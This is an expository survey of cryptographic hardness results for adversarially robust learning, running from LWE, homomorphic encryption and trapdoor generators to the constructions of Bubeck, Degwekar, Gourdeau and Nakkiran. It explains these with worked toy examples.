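# Cryptographic hardness of adversarial robustness: learning tasks built from homomorphic encryption and related tools

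## Adversarial examples, efficient learners and encryption

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice, but *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) traces the first attacks to spam filters and malware detectors. Attackers have since broken many proposed defenses, and it is still unclear why models are so hard to defend. For some tasks, there may be no model that resists attack. For others, a resistant model may exist, but learning it may take far more data than learning an ordinary one. Or there may be enough data, but finding or running the resistant model may take impractically long.

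Cryptographic hardness of adversarial robustness is the study of computational obstacles to learning robust models. Since 2018, researchers have used encryption and related tools to build learning tasks in which a model easily learns to answer ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make inputs that every learner within a given computing budget gets wrong. The proofs share the idea that a learner able to answer the attacker's inputs correctly could also break the encryption.

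### Learning tasks

In a simple learning task, each input is a string of 1,000 random bits, and the correct answer is the bit at one position, which is the same in every string. A learner that does not know the position can find it from labeled samples, which are strings given with their correct answers. Each sample rules out about half of the remaining wrong positions, so after 20 samples almost certainly only the right one is left.

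In the example, a distribution D produces the inputs, which are uniformly random strings, and a rule h gives the correct answer for each. An input drawn from D is a natural input. The error of a model f is the probability that it gets a natural input wrong, err(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)] for x drawn from D, and ε is the largest error a useful model may have.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines a learning task as a distribution over pairs (D, h). In the example, somebody picks the position at random and then keeps it fixed. Everyone knows how the pair is chosen, but the learner can find out about the chosen pair only from samples.

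*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) explains why the pair (D, h) has to be chosen at random. The paper models every algorithm as a circuit, a network of logic gates, and measures its computing budget by its size, the number of gates. A circuit may have any information built into it, so if the pair never varied, some circuit would already contain the rule and there would be nothing to learn. The random choice also makes it possible to use cryptography, because what is chosen can be an encryption key.

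A task is learnable to error ε by circuits of size S if some circuit of that size reads samples and, with high probability, outputs a model with error at most ε. This is close to the standard notion of "probably approximately correct" learning, but that notion requires success on every input distribution, whereas here the task specifies which distributions can occur. The standard notion also counts any polynomial running time as efficient, meaning any time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Głuch and colleagues need a finer measure because some of their results depend on whether one party has the square of the other's computational budget.

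### Two kinds of adversarial example

In the older and more familiar kind of attack, the attacker changes a natural input x slightly, say by flipping at most r of its bits. Degwekar and colleagues call a classifier robust if, for more than 99% of natural inputs x, it assigns the correct label for x to every x′ within distance r of x.

Robustness is judged here against the correct answer for the original input. So in the 1,000-bit example no classifier is robust, even for r = 1, because flipping the bit at the secret position turns a string with answer 0 into an ordinary string with answer 1. Computational limits do not cause this failure. Attributing a lack of robustness to computational limits requires a task in which inputs with different answers lie far apart, so that a robust classifier exists in principle.

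Degwekar and colleagues call a task hard only if there is one efficient attacker whose altered inputs no efficient classifier, or none that a learner can efficiently find, labels correctly with probability noticeably above one half. The attacker must be efficient because bad inputs near the good ones do no harm if nobody can find them. The same attacker must also defeat all the classifiers, which is much more than the usual experiment establishes, where someone tunes an attack to one model and then checks how many others it fools.

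The other kind drops the limit on distance, so the attacker may submit any input. This better suits a program that reads web pages, since a hostile page need not be a small change to an existing one. But without some other restriction, the attacker's job becomes too easy. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss point out that the attacker could send inputs that never occur naturally and whose correct answer is hard for anyone to find. A defender would not need to answer those inputs and could flag them as foreign instead.

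They therefore also require that the inputs look natural, meaning that any defender within the budget flags them about as often as it flags natural ones. This condition is also trivial to meet on its own, because the attacker can pass on natural inputs unchanged, but it is hard to meet both conditions with the same inputs.

"Looks natural" has an exact meaning, which comes from cryptography. A referee tosses a coin to choose between two distributions, draws a sample from the chosen one, and shows it to an observer, who has to say which distribution it came from. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. If the observer succeeds with probability 1/2 + γ, its advantage is γ. Two distributions are indistinguishable for circuits of size S if no circuit of that size has more than a tiny advantage. In the asymptotic version, the observer may use any polynomial amount of time, and its advantage must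 be negligible, meaning that as the input length n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other fixed power of 1/n.

Two distributions can be indistinguishable in this sense even if they share no elements, because the definition limits the observer's time. An observer with unlimited time might be able to tell them apart.

### Public-key encryption

Encryption is designed to produce such pairs of distributions. A public-key encryption scheme generates two keys. Anyone may have the public key pk and encrypt with it, but only the owner of the secret key sk can decrypt the result.

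The standard security condition is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. An attacker receives the public key, with which it can encrypt as many messages of its own choosing as it likes. Then it receives one more ciphertext, an encryption of either 0 or 1, and outputs a bit as its guess. The scheme is secure if for every efficient attacker A the difference

|Pr[A(pk, Enc(pk, 0)) = 1] − Pr[A(pk, Enc(pk, 1)) = 1]|

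is negligible. Encryptions of 0 and encryptions of 1 are then indistinguishable, although they never coincide in a scheme that decrypts without mistakes.

Encryption therefore has to be random. If a message always produced the same ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt 0 and 1 and compare the results with the one it saw. So each bit has a vast number of possible ciphertexts, and encrypting it means picking one of them at random.

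### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) also lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes how a client could use it to have a hired worker process data without being able to see it. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978, and Gentry found the first scheme in 2009. Głuch and colleagues use FHE to build a learning task that has a transferable attack, a single attack procedure whose natural-looking inputs fool every defender within a given budget.

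An FHE scheme has four procedures:

- **Key generation** takes a security parameter λ, which sets the strength of the keys, and outputs a public key and a secret key.
- **Encryption** takes the public key and a bit, and outputs a ciphertext.
- **Decryption** takes the secret key and a ciphertext, and outputs a bit.
- **Evaluation** takes the public key, a circuit C and ciphertexts of the bits x₁, …, xₙ, and outputs a new ciphertext. Decrypting that ciphertext gives C(x₁, …, xₙ), except with negligible probability.

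The scheme must also be compact, meaning that the output of evaluation stays short however large the circuit C is. Without this requirement, evaluation could append a description of C to the old ciphertexts and leave the owner of the secret key to decrypt them and compute C. The security condition is still IND-CPA, because evaluation uses only public information and so gives an attacker nothing that the attacker could not already compute.

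### Learning with errors

Most homomorphic encryption rests on a problem about linear equations, learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005 in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*. The problem is to find a secret vector s of n numbers from linear equations about it that are each slightly wrong. All arithmetic is modulo a whole number q, so numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach q. Each equation consists of a random vector a and the number b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e, where ⟨a, s⟩ is the inner product a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and e is a small random error. A second version, equivalent to the first when q is not too large, is to distinguish such pairs (a, b) from pairs in which b is chosen at random.

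Without the errors, about n equations would determine s, and Gaussian elimination would solve them quickly. But elimination adds multiples of the equations together. Regev explains in a later survey, *The Learning with Errors Problem*, that this amplifies the errors until the final equations contain essentially no information.

A set of course notes, also titled *The Learning with Errors Problem*, describes a simple secret-key encryption scheme based on LWE. To encrypt a bit m, the sender picks a random vector a and a small error e, and sends the pair (a, b) with b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e + m·q/2, where q/2 is rounded to a whole number. The term ⟨a, s⟩ masks the bit. The owner of s subtracts this term from b and decodes the bit as 0 if the result is less than q/4 away from 0, and as 1 otherwise.

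For example, let q = 97 and s = (12, 31). The code for the bit 1 is 48, and the threshold q/4 is a little over 24. One encryption of 1 uses a = (5, 40). The inner product is 5·12 + 40·31 = 1300, which is 39 modulo 97. With an error of 2, this gives b = 39 + 2 + 48 = 89. A second encryption of 1 uses a = (7, 11), whose inner product is 37 modulo 97, and an error of −1, which gives b = 37 − 1 + 48 = 84. The two ciphertexts look unrelated, although both encrypt 1.

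Now add them, component by component. The result is the vector (12, 51) and the number 89 + 84 = 173, which is 76 modulo 97. It is a valid ciphertext, and it decrypts to 0:

| Ciphertext | a | b | ⟨a, s⟩ | b − ⟨a, s⟩ | Distance from 0 | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 40) | 89 | 39 | 50 | 47 | 1 |
| Second | (7, 11) | 84 | 37 | 47 | 47 | 1 |
| Sum | (12, 51) | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
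| Product | (35, 52) | 7 | 92 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The two codes for 1 add up to 96, one step short of a full turn of the clock, and the errors 2 and −1 happen to add up to the missing step. So adding ciphertexts computes the exclusive or (XOR) of the hidden bits, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Whoever adds the ciphertexts needs no key and learns neither bit.

The same trick yields a public-key scheme, essentially Regev's. The owner of s publishes a long list of encryptions of 0 as the public key. To encrypt a bit, anyone can add up a random selection from the list and then add 48 to the last component of the sum if the bit is 1.

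The errors keep an eavesdropper from finding the key by simply solving linear equations. Suppose the eavesdropper knows that both of the original ciphertexts hide a 1. Subtracting 48 from 89 and from 84 leaves two equations in two unknowns, 5s₁ + 40s₂ ≈ 41 and 7s₁ + 11s₂ ≈ 36. Solving them as if they were exact gives (10, 41), which is not the key. In a toy this small, the eavesdropper could try all 9,409 possible keys, but real schemes use vectors with hundreds of entries.

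XOR alone is not enough to evaluate every circuit. A scheme also needs multiplication, which on bits is the logical AND. In the last row of the table, the ciphertexts are multiplied component by component, and the result decrypts to 0 even though 1 times 1 is 1. This method fails because decryption subtracts a mask that is linear in the secret. The product of two such expressions contains products of the secret's entries, which a ciphertext of the form (a, b) has no component for. Schemes get around this partly by publishing extra material.

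The other obstacle is that errors add up when ciphertexts are added. For example, ten encryptions of 1, each with an error of −2, sum to 10·46 = 460 once the mask is removed, which is 72 modulo 97. That is 25 steps from 0, just over the threshold, so the sum decrypts to 1, although the XOR of ten ones is 0. Multiplication makes errors grow much faster. A scheme that can add and multiply only until the errors become too large for correct decryption is not yet fully homomorphic.

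Gentry's solution was bootstrapping. The owner publishes an encryption of the secret key. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, whoever is computing uses the encrypted key to run the decryption procedure on it under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same bit, whose error comes only from this last step. Bootstrapping is still the standard method. *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) describes it for TFHE, a scheme designed to evaluate logic circuits quickly, in which one bootstrapping step can both reduce a ciphertext's noise and apply a function to the encrypted value.

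Publishing an encryption of one's own secret key requires an extra assumption, known as circular security. Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan (2014), in *Efficient Fully Homomorphic Encryption from (Standard) LWE*, avoid it with a "leveled" scheme, in which the owner fixes in advance how many layers of gates the circuits may have. The security of this scheme depends on LWE alone, and only removing the limit requires a weak form of circular security. The limit hardly matters for a learning task if the model run under encryption is simple.

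### What a reduction proves

Nobody has proved that LWE is hard for every efficient algorithm, and such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. Cryptographers instead prove reductions, which turn any algorithm that breaks the encryption into an algorithm that solves the underlying problem.

The toy scheme has a short security proof. Suppose an algorithm A guesses the bit hidden in a ciphertext correctly with probability 1/2 + γ. A tester can then use A to help decide whether a pair (a, u) is an LWE sample or random numbers. The tester picks a random bit m, adds 48 to u if m is 1, and gives the resulting pair to A. If (a, u) was an LWE sample, the new pair is an encryption of m, and A guesses m with probability 1/2 + γ. If u was random, u + 48 is equally random, so the pair contains no information about m and A is right half the time. Answering "LWE" whenever A guesses correctly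 therefore beats blind guessing by an amount proportional to γ. If A first needs encryptions of messages it knows, the tester can make them in the same way from further pairs from the same source.

The argument assumes nothing about how A works, so it covers every algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of yet, and in the learning setting every architecture and training method. It also preserves limits on circuit size, because the wrapper around A adds very little work. If no circuit of size S solves LWE, then no circuit of slightly smaller size breaks the scheme. The conclusion depends on the assumption that LWE is hard, and it holds on average over the random choice of key, so a particular key may be weak.

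Reductions can also be chained. Regev's main reason for believing that LWE is hard is a reduction from problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An efficient algorithm for LWE would solve even the hardest instances of those problems. For the values of q most useful in practice, however, the reduction from the standard lattice problems uses a quantum algorithm.

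To apply this to a learning task, one assumes there is a learner that answers the attacker's inputs well, then uses it to break the encryption. But the learner needs labeled samples, so whoever runs the reduction must produce them without the secret key.

### Why unlearnable decryption is not enough

Public-key encryption lets anyone generate examples of decryption, a fact learning theorists have used for decades. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), treat the eavesdropper as a learner. She has the public key, so she can encrypt messages of her choice and record as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she wants. These pairs are labeled samples of the decryption function. If she could learn that function from them, she could decrypt other people's messages.

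Brakerski's *When Homomorphism Becomes a Liability* gives the argument with numbers. Suppose a learner needs t samples to label the next one correctly with probability 0.9, and the scheme decrypts wrongly with probability at most 1/(10(t + 1)). The attacker makes t samples, trains the learner, and applies the model to the ciphertext it wants to read. The learner fails with probability at most 0.1, and the chance that any of the t + 1 ciphertexts is faulty is also at most 0.1. The attacker therefore decrypts correctly with probability at least 0.8, which breaks the scheme.

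The result is interesting because the function is simple. Anyone who has the secret key can decrypt with a small circuit, so a good model exists, but the learner cannot find it. Kearns and Valiant contrasted this with the one-time pad, where two correspondents share a long table of random bits and there is no short rule to discover. They then looked for the simplest functions that are still hard to learn. A polynomial-time learner for Boolean formulas, finite automata, or constant-depth threshold circuits (a simplified sort of neural network) would break the RSA cryptosystem, even if its predictions were only slightly better than chance.

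The tasks considered here need a gap between natural and adversarial inputs. An efficient learner must reach a small error ε on natural inputs, but every learner within the budget, including that one, must fail on inputs that an attacker makes. Kearns–Valiant tasks lack this gap because their natural inputs are already too hard. Every efficient learner produces a model that is barely more accurate than random guessing, so nobody would deploy it, and it fails even without an attack.

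The gap seems almost contradictory when the attacker's inputs must also look natural. A model with error ε gets nearly all natural inputs right, so inputs on which it fails more often cannot come from the natural distribution, yet the defender must be unable to notice this. In particular, the defender must be unable to check its own answers, since otherwise it could detect the attack by counting its mistakes on a large enough batch.

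A gap is easier to construct when the changes are bounded in size. Degwekar and colleagues start from a Kearns–Valiant task, append the correct answer to each natural input as one extra bit, and protect the rest of the input with an error-correcting code so that small changes cannot destroy it. A learner can then classify natural inputs correctly by using the extra bit. An attacker can erase that bit, which leaves the learner with the original task that no efficient learner can solve.

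## A label hidden behind a pseudorandom generator (2018)

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, introduced the trick of appending the correct answer to each input. They wanted to explain why attackers could fool every known classifier, and as far as they knew, nobody had yet linked this to limits on computation. They listed four possible explanations:

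1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data is enough to identify a robust classifier, but computing it from the data is intractable.
4. There is an efficient way to find a robust classifier, and nobody has hit on it yet.

There was some evidence that no robust classifier exists. Fawzi and colleagues had shown that when a smooth function generates images from Gaussian random numbers, every classifier has adversarial examples within a certain distance. This distance is larger when the function can vary more sharply. But people classify images well, and small changes rarely fool them. Bubeck and colleagues take this as a sign that the distance is too large to matter for real images.

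Schmidt and colleagues found a task, separating two clouds of points in d dimensions, where one sample is enough to learn an ordinary classifier but a robust one takes at least about √d samples. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the need for data cannot get much worse than this. Suppose that the robust classifier is on a finite list. A learner with unlimited time can test every classifier on the list against the samples and all their small alterations, and keep the one that fails least. The number of samples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, so about d samples are enough to choose among 2^d candidates, although testing them all takes time exponential in d.

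Most work on defenses relies on the fourth explanation being true. In 2018 this work was not going well. The best defense classified fewer than half the images in a standard collection correctly under very small attacks, while undefended models classified over 95% of unaltered images correctly. These results don't prove that no efficient method exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn showed that the third explanation is possible by constructing a task for which it is true.

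### A task that defeats statistical queries

The first task is hard for a restricted class of learners called statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a function of the input and the label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, with an error of at most τ. It has no access to individual samples. About T/τ² ordinary samples are enough to simulate an algorithm that makes T queries. The class includes logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks. It excludes nearest-neighbor methods, which compare individual samples.

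The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, except along a few secret directions. Along those directions, each class is concentrated in narrow spikes, and the spikes of one class fall between those of the other. Both classes match the Gaussian in mean, variance and many higher moments, so a query reveals almost nothing unless it happens to line up with the secret directions. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular ways to choose these directions, and each query can test only a tiny fraction of them. A learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

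Anyone who knows the secret directions can tell which comb a point belongs to. The gaps between the teeth add up over those directions, and the classifier tolerates changes of size close to √(log d) for inputs of length about √d.

So far, the task is hard even without an attacker. To make it easy on natural inputs, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can then separate the classes using this coordinate. But an attacker allowed to make changes larger than ρ can erase the difference, so a robust classifier has to tell the classes apart from the combs alone.

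Hardness for statistical queries is good evidence of hardness in general, but not proof. The only known problems that need exponentially many queries and still have a fast algorithm involve linear equations over finite fields, which Gaussian elimination solves. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) later showed that any efficient algorithm for a close variant, in which the teeth are evenly spaced, would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. The variant is closely related to a version of learning with errors that uses real numbers instead of integers.

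### Random strings and generator outputs

In November 2018, Yin Tat Lee joined the three to write *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018). They sought a hardness result that applies to all efficient learners under a cryptographic assumption. They also wanted a classifier that tolerates much larger changes to its input.

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. With a generator that turns 500 bits into 1,000, one class in the learning task consists of the generator's outputs, and the other consists of uniformly random 1,000-bit strings.

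A robust classifier for this task exists because the generator has at most 2^500 outputs among 2^1000 strings. Fewer than 2^469 strings lie within 100 bit flips of any given string, so fewer than 2^969 lie within 100 flips of some output, which is less than one string in two billion. The classifier labels a string "generator" if it is within 50 flips of an output. After any 50 flips, it is still right about every output, and it is wrong about a random string only if that string began within 100 flips of an output, which happens for less than one in two billion.

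The same argument works for strings of every length n, with a fixed fraction of the bits flipped. Flipping k bits moves a string by a Euclidean distance of √k, so the classifier tolerates changes proportional to √n. Bubeck and colleagues call such a classifier maximally robust because no two n-bit strings are more than √n apart.

A robust classifier exists for this task, but computing its answers is intractable, even given a full description of it. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing, even on unaltered inputs. This case was missing from the list of four. Degwekar and colleagues later arranged the resulting five cases as five "worlds" of robust learning, with the new case second.

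### A generator with a trapdoor

The third explanation requires a robust classifier that is efficient to run but hard to find. This calls for a trapdoor pseudorandom generator, which comes with a secret key. Anyone with the key can quickly tell the generator's outputs from random strings, which is computationally infeasible without it.

Bubeck and colleagues use the generator from *A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (Blum, Blum and Shub, 1986), which is built from repeated squaring. All arithmetic is modulo N = pq, where p and q are large primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The pair of primes is the trapdoor.

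A number that is a square modulo N and shares no factor with N has four square roots modulo N. Because of the condition on the primes, exactly one of the four is itself a square. If one starts from a square and keeps squaring, each step can therefore be undone in only one way that stays among the squares. Squaring requires only N, but undoing it requires the primes because, as Reyzin's *Working with composite moduli and the Blum-Blum-Shub generator* explains, anyone who could extract square roots could also factor N.

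Blum and colleagues give a small example with N = 7 · 19 = 133. Starting from 4, repeated squaring modulo N gives 16, 123, 100, 25, 93, and then 4 again. The four square roots of 4 are 2, 40, 93 and 131, and only 93 is itself a square modulo N. Any two roots that are not negatives of each other can be used to factor N. For example, 2 + 93 = 95, and the greatest common divisor of 95 and 133 is 19.

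The generator outputs the parity of each number in the sequence, 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd. For the learning task, Bubeck and colleagues run the sequence backwards. A string in the generator class begins with the seed, which determines the starting square, and continues with the parities of the successive square roots. If the starting square is 4, the roots are 93, 25, 100, 123 and 16, and the parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.

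Someone who has the primes can test any string by computing the roots and comparing parities. The generator's outputs always pass, while a random string passes only if every parity happens to match, and the probability of that halves with each additional bit. To someone without the primes, the parities look random even though the seed is visible.

A learner with unlimited time would need only about n samples to pick out the right classifier, because the key has about n bits and so there are about 2^n candidates.

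### The label and the attacker

The extra coordinate again makes natural inputs easy to classify. In the version that Degwekar and colleagues describe, it is a bit added to the front of every string, 0 for generator outputs and 1 for random strings.

The attacker sets the first bit to 0. This changes one bit in half of the inputs and leaves the others unchanged, and the attacker doesn't need to know the primes or the model under attack. Any trained model must now distinguish generator outputs from random strings without the trapdoor.

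### From a robust learner to quadratic residuosity

The proof that this is hard relies on the difficulty of deciding whether a number z is a square modulo N. The Jacobi symbol, which is quick to compute, rules out half of all numbers, and exactly half of the remaining numbers are squares. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that, without the prime factors of N, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these squares from the remaining non-squares noticeably better than by guessing.

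Suppose an efficient learner produced models that classify the attacker's inputs correctly with probability 1/2 + γ. One could then use the learner to break the assumption, in outline as follows.

The learner first needs labeled samples. Random strings are easy to produce, and producing generator strings requires only N. The sampler starts from a random square, squares repeatedly, and writes down the last number followed by the parities in reverse order. This runs the generator in its easy direction, while the model has to work in the hard one.

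The trained model can tell genuine parities from random bits. Replacing the m parities in a genuine string with random bits, one at a time from the far end, lowers the model's rate of answering "generator" by 2γ in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 2γ/m or more. At that position the model's answers depend on whether the parity is right, so the model can be used to guess the parity of a root from the numbers that come after the root in the squaring order.

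Suppose the Jacobi symbol does not settle whether z is a square. One of the roots of z² is itself a square. That root is z if z is a square and N − z if not. Since N is odd, one of these two numbers is even and the other is odd, so a guess at the root's parity is also a guess at whether z is a square. In the example, 40 and 93 both have the square 4. A predictor that receives 4 and outputs "odd" has identified 93, not 40, as the square.

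Even a small advantage over random guessing would break the assumption. Multiplying z by the square of a random number gives a fresh instance of the problem, which is a square exactly when z is, so one can test many such instances and take a majority vote.

### What happens when the seed is damaged

The argument so far shows that an efficient learner cannot find a robust classifier. The third explanation also requires that an efficient robust classifier exists, and Degwekar and colleagues found a gap here. The classifier from the volume argument tolerates many flips but is not efficient, while the efficient classifier that uses the trapdoor was only shown to work on undamaged strings.

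The weak point is the number from which the roots are computed. If an attacker flips a single bit of it, the owner of the primes computes the wrong roots and gets parities unrelated to the string. The owner can try every way of flipping the bits back. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are 1,000 ways to undo one flip and 499,500 ways to undo two, which is manageable, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to undo ten. The search takes polynomial time only if the number of flips stays constant as the strings get longer.

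Nobody knows a better method for this generator. Degwekar and colleagues point out that if the attacker deletes the whole number, it is a long-standing open question in computational number theory whether the primes still help to recognize the output. They also leave open whether the primes help if each bit is flipped with probability 1/√n.

In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, which combines the two 2018 papers, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) accept the objection and adopt the repair that Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan had suggested. They encode everything except the label bit with an error-correcting code. The owner of the primes first decodes the string, which works even if an attacker has flipped a fixed fraction of the bits, and then tests the parities. The task remains just as hard to learn because anyone can do the encoding, so a learner that works on encoded strings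 could also be used on plain ones by encoding them first. Degwekar and colleagues later built tasks around such codes from weaker assumptions.

### The device without the generator

Appending the label as an extra bit also works without a pseudorandom generator. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) apply this technique to an arbitrary task that is hard to learn. They repeat every input bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct answer once. A majority vote within each block undoes any k flips, so a robust classifier exists if the original task has a good classifier. An adversary can flip the single answer bit, so a learner that was robust to k flips would have learned the original task.

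This assumes only that some task is hard to learn, which is slightly weaker than assuming that one-way functions exist. However, repetition is an inefficient code that protects against changes to only about one bit in 2n, and Gourdeau and colleagues note that better codes raise this fraction. In 2026 Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss used a similar technique with public-key encryption.

The construction's generality also limits its relevance to adversarial examples in practice. Even before any attack, no efficient learner could have handled the underlying task without being given the answer. An image classifier would be in the same position only if it relied on some fragile cue and the rest of the picture were practically impossible to learn from. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether a similar result holds for natural distributions, and add that there is no agreement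 on what a natural distribution of images would look like.

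## Tasks from one-way functions and noisy codewords (2019)

The repaired version of the 2018 task combines a trapdoor generator with an error-correcting code. Degwekar and colleagues showed that, with the code, the task can be built from any one-way function instead of a trapdoor generator. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, and most cryptography is impossible without one. They also built two other kinds of task. In one, no efficient robust classifier exists, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption. In the other, a learner can learn everything about the natural inputs and still be unable to classify the attacker's inputs. In all of these tasks, the attacker makes small changes to a natural input.

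### One attacker against every learner

Let D₀ and D₁ be the distributions of inputs with the answers 0 and 1. For robust classifiers to count as hard to learn, Degwekar and colleagues require an efficient attacker P such that, for every classifier R that an efficient learner outputs,

Pr[R(P(x)) = b] ≤ 1/2 + negl(n).

Here b is the result of a coin toss, x is drawn from D_b, and negl(n) is a negligible amount. They call this attacker constructive because it produces the bad inputs, and universal because the same attacker defeats every learner.

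The attacker has to choose P first, so a learner may know exactly how P works, apply it to its own samples and train on the results, and still do no better than guessing. This strong definition makes the tasks more convincing as counterexamples, but it excludes tasks where every model has weak points that differ from model to model. That exclusion weakens the paper's converse theorem, which derives cryptography from hard tasks.

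In a stricter version, P holds every efficient classifier to chance, learned or not, so no efficient robust classifier exists.

### A pseudorandom function inside a code

A pseudorandom function family contains one function F_k for each key k. Anyone with the key can compute F_k quickly. Someone without the key may ask for its value at as many points as they like, but cannot efficiently tell F_k from a function whose values are chosen uniformly at random. Such families exist if one-way functions do.

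In the task, F_k takes n − 1 bits and returns one bit. Each input starts as a pair (x, c), where x is a random string and c is a single bit. In class 0, c equals F_k(x), and in class 1 it is the opposite bit. An error-correcting code then stretches the n bits of the pair to m bits, where m is a fixed multiple of n. Finally, the label goes in front:

- D₀ consists of the strings (0, Encode(x, F_k(x))).
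- D₁ consists of the strings (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x))).

A learner can classify natural inputs by reading the first bit. Someone with the key k ignores that bit, decodes the rest to recover (x, c), and answers 0 if F_k(x) = c and 1 otherwise. The code corrects up to m/8 changed bits, so this classifier is right on every input in which an attacker has changed no more than that.

The task needs both the code and the key. Without the code, an attacker could flip c and turn an input of one class into an input of the other. The code alone would not make robust learning hard, because anyone can decode. A learner without the key can recover x and c perfectly from an attacked input and still not know which class they belong to.

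The attacker sets the first bit to 0. To see that this defeats every efficient learner, suppose that some learner's models classified the attacked inputs correctly with probability 1/2 + γ. A tester could then use this learner to find out whether an unknown function f is F_k or truly random. The tester picks random strings x and random labels, queries f for the values f(x), and builds training samples from them. After training, it builds one more input from a new x, sets the first bit to 0, and checks whether the model classifies it correctly.

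If f is F_k, the model succeeds with probability 1/2 + γ. If f is random, its value at the new x is an independent random bit, so c contains no information about the class and the model is right half the time. This difference would distinguish F_k from a random function. The argument fails only if the new x already appeared in training, which almost never happens. When x has 199 bits, a billion samples cover at most a billion of about 8 × 10⁵⁹ possible inputs.

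Learning theorists have long used this argument for ordinary learning. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Valiant noted in his founding paper on the subject that pseudorandom functions are hard to learn, even though a modest number of examples contain enough information to identify them.

The 2018 construction needed a trapdoor because its classifier had to recognize the outputs of a generator. With a pseudorandom function, the ordinary key is enough because its owner can recompute the function and compare the outputs.

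The tolerance could be raised from m/8 to almost m/4 changes with known codes. Degwekar and colleagues mention, but do not work out, a version with list decoding, in which the decoder returns a short list of candidates instead of a single answer. This would raise the tolerance to almost m/2. The function would then need n output bits, since with a single bit every candidate on the list would fit one class or the other.

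As in the earlier constructions, however, removing the label bit makes the task hard even without an attacker. A learner that has seen F_k(x) can write down the inputs of both classes for that x, but it cannot produce a correctly labeled input for a new x.

### Starting from any task that is hard to learn

The construction of Gourdeau and colleagues doesn't need a pseudorandom function. It repeats every bit of the input 2k + 1 times and appends the answer once. For k = 1, the input 101 with answer 1 becomes 1110001111.

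Their proof turns a robust learner for the long strings into an ordinary learner for the original task. Given labeled samples of the original task, one repeats the bits of each sample, appends its known answer and runs the robust learner on the resulting strings. To classify a new input, one repeats its bits, appends 0 and runs the resulting model on that string. The string is a natural input if the true answer is 0 and one flip away from a natural input if the answer is 1, and a robust model has to tolerate that flip. The model is therefore wrong with probability at most ε, which contradicts the assumption that the original task is hard.

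The proof works for two definitions of robustness. One compares the model's output on the changed input with the correct answer for the original input, and the other compares it with the correct answer for the changed input. The correct rule in this task takes a majority vote in each block and ignores the last bit, so k flips never change the correct answer and the two definitions agree. The result also extends to learners that can get the answer to any input they choose, provided the original task is hard for such learners too.

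In the 2021 journal version, Gourdeau and colleagues assumed a task that is hard to learn on average, where they had previously assumed only one that is hard to learn. Such a task exists if one-way functions exist. Earlier work had also derived cryptographic tools from average-case hardness of learning, so their assumption is closer in strength to the existence of one-way functions than it first appeared.

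The conclusion is weaker than that of Degwekar and colleagues in one respect. It rules out robust learners that can be made as accurate as desired, but a learner might still do much better than chance on the attacked inputs if the original task allows it. Degwekar and colleagues exclude this possibility by using pseudorandom functions, which nobody can predict even slightly better than chance.

### Robust classifiers that exist but take too long to run

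The second kind of task goes back to *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019), which suggested that robust classifiers may have to be more complex than ordinary ones. If so, a search among simple models won't find a robust one, no matter how much data and time it has.

Nakkiran's first example has n coordinates, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and to its opposite with probability 0.49. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum is about 2,000 in the direction of the label, give or take about 300, so its sign is almost always right. Random noise of up to 1/2 in every coordinate mostly cancels out, but an attacker who can move every coordinate by 1/2 can shift the sum by 50,000 and flip its sign. Every other linear rule is vulnerable too. A rule that sums some of the coordinates becomes more accurate but also more fragile as it includes more of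 them. Rounding each coordinate back to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes the attack completely.

Nakkiran acknowledged that rounding is hardly a complex operation, and the second example makes the gap exponential. It uses a function g from n bits to one bit that is hard on average, meaning that even algorithms that run in time exponential in n predict g(x) barely better than guessing. Proving that such functions exist requires no assumption. A random function has only a minute probability of agreeing with any particular small circuit on noticeably more than half of all inputs, and there are few enough small circuits that it most likely does so with none of them.

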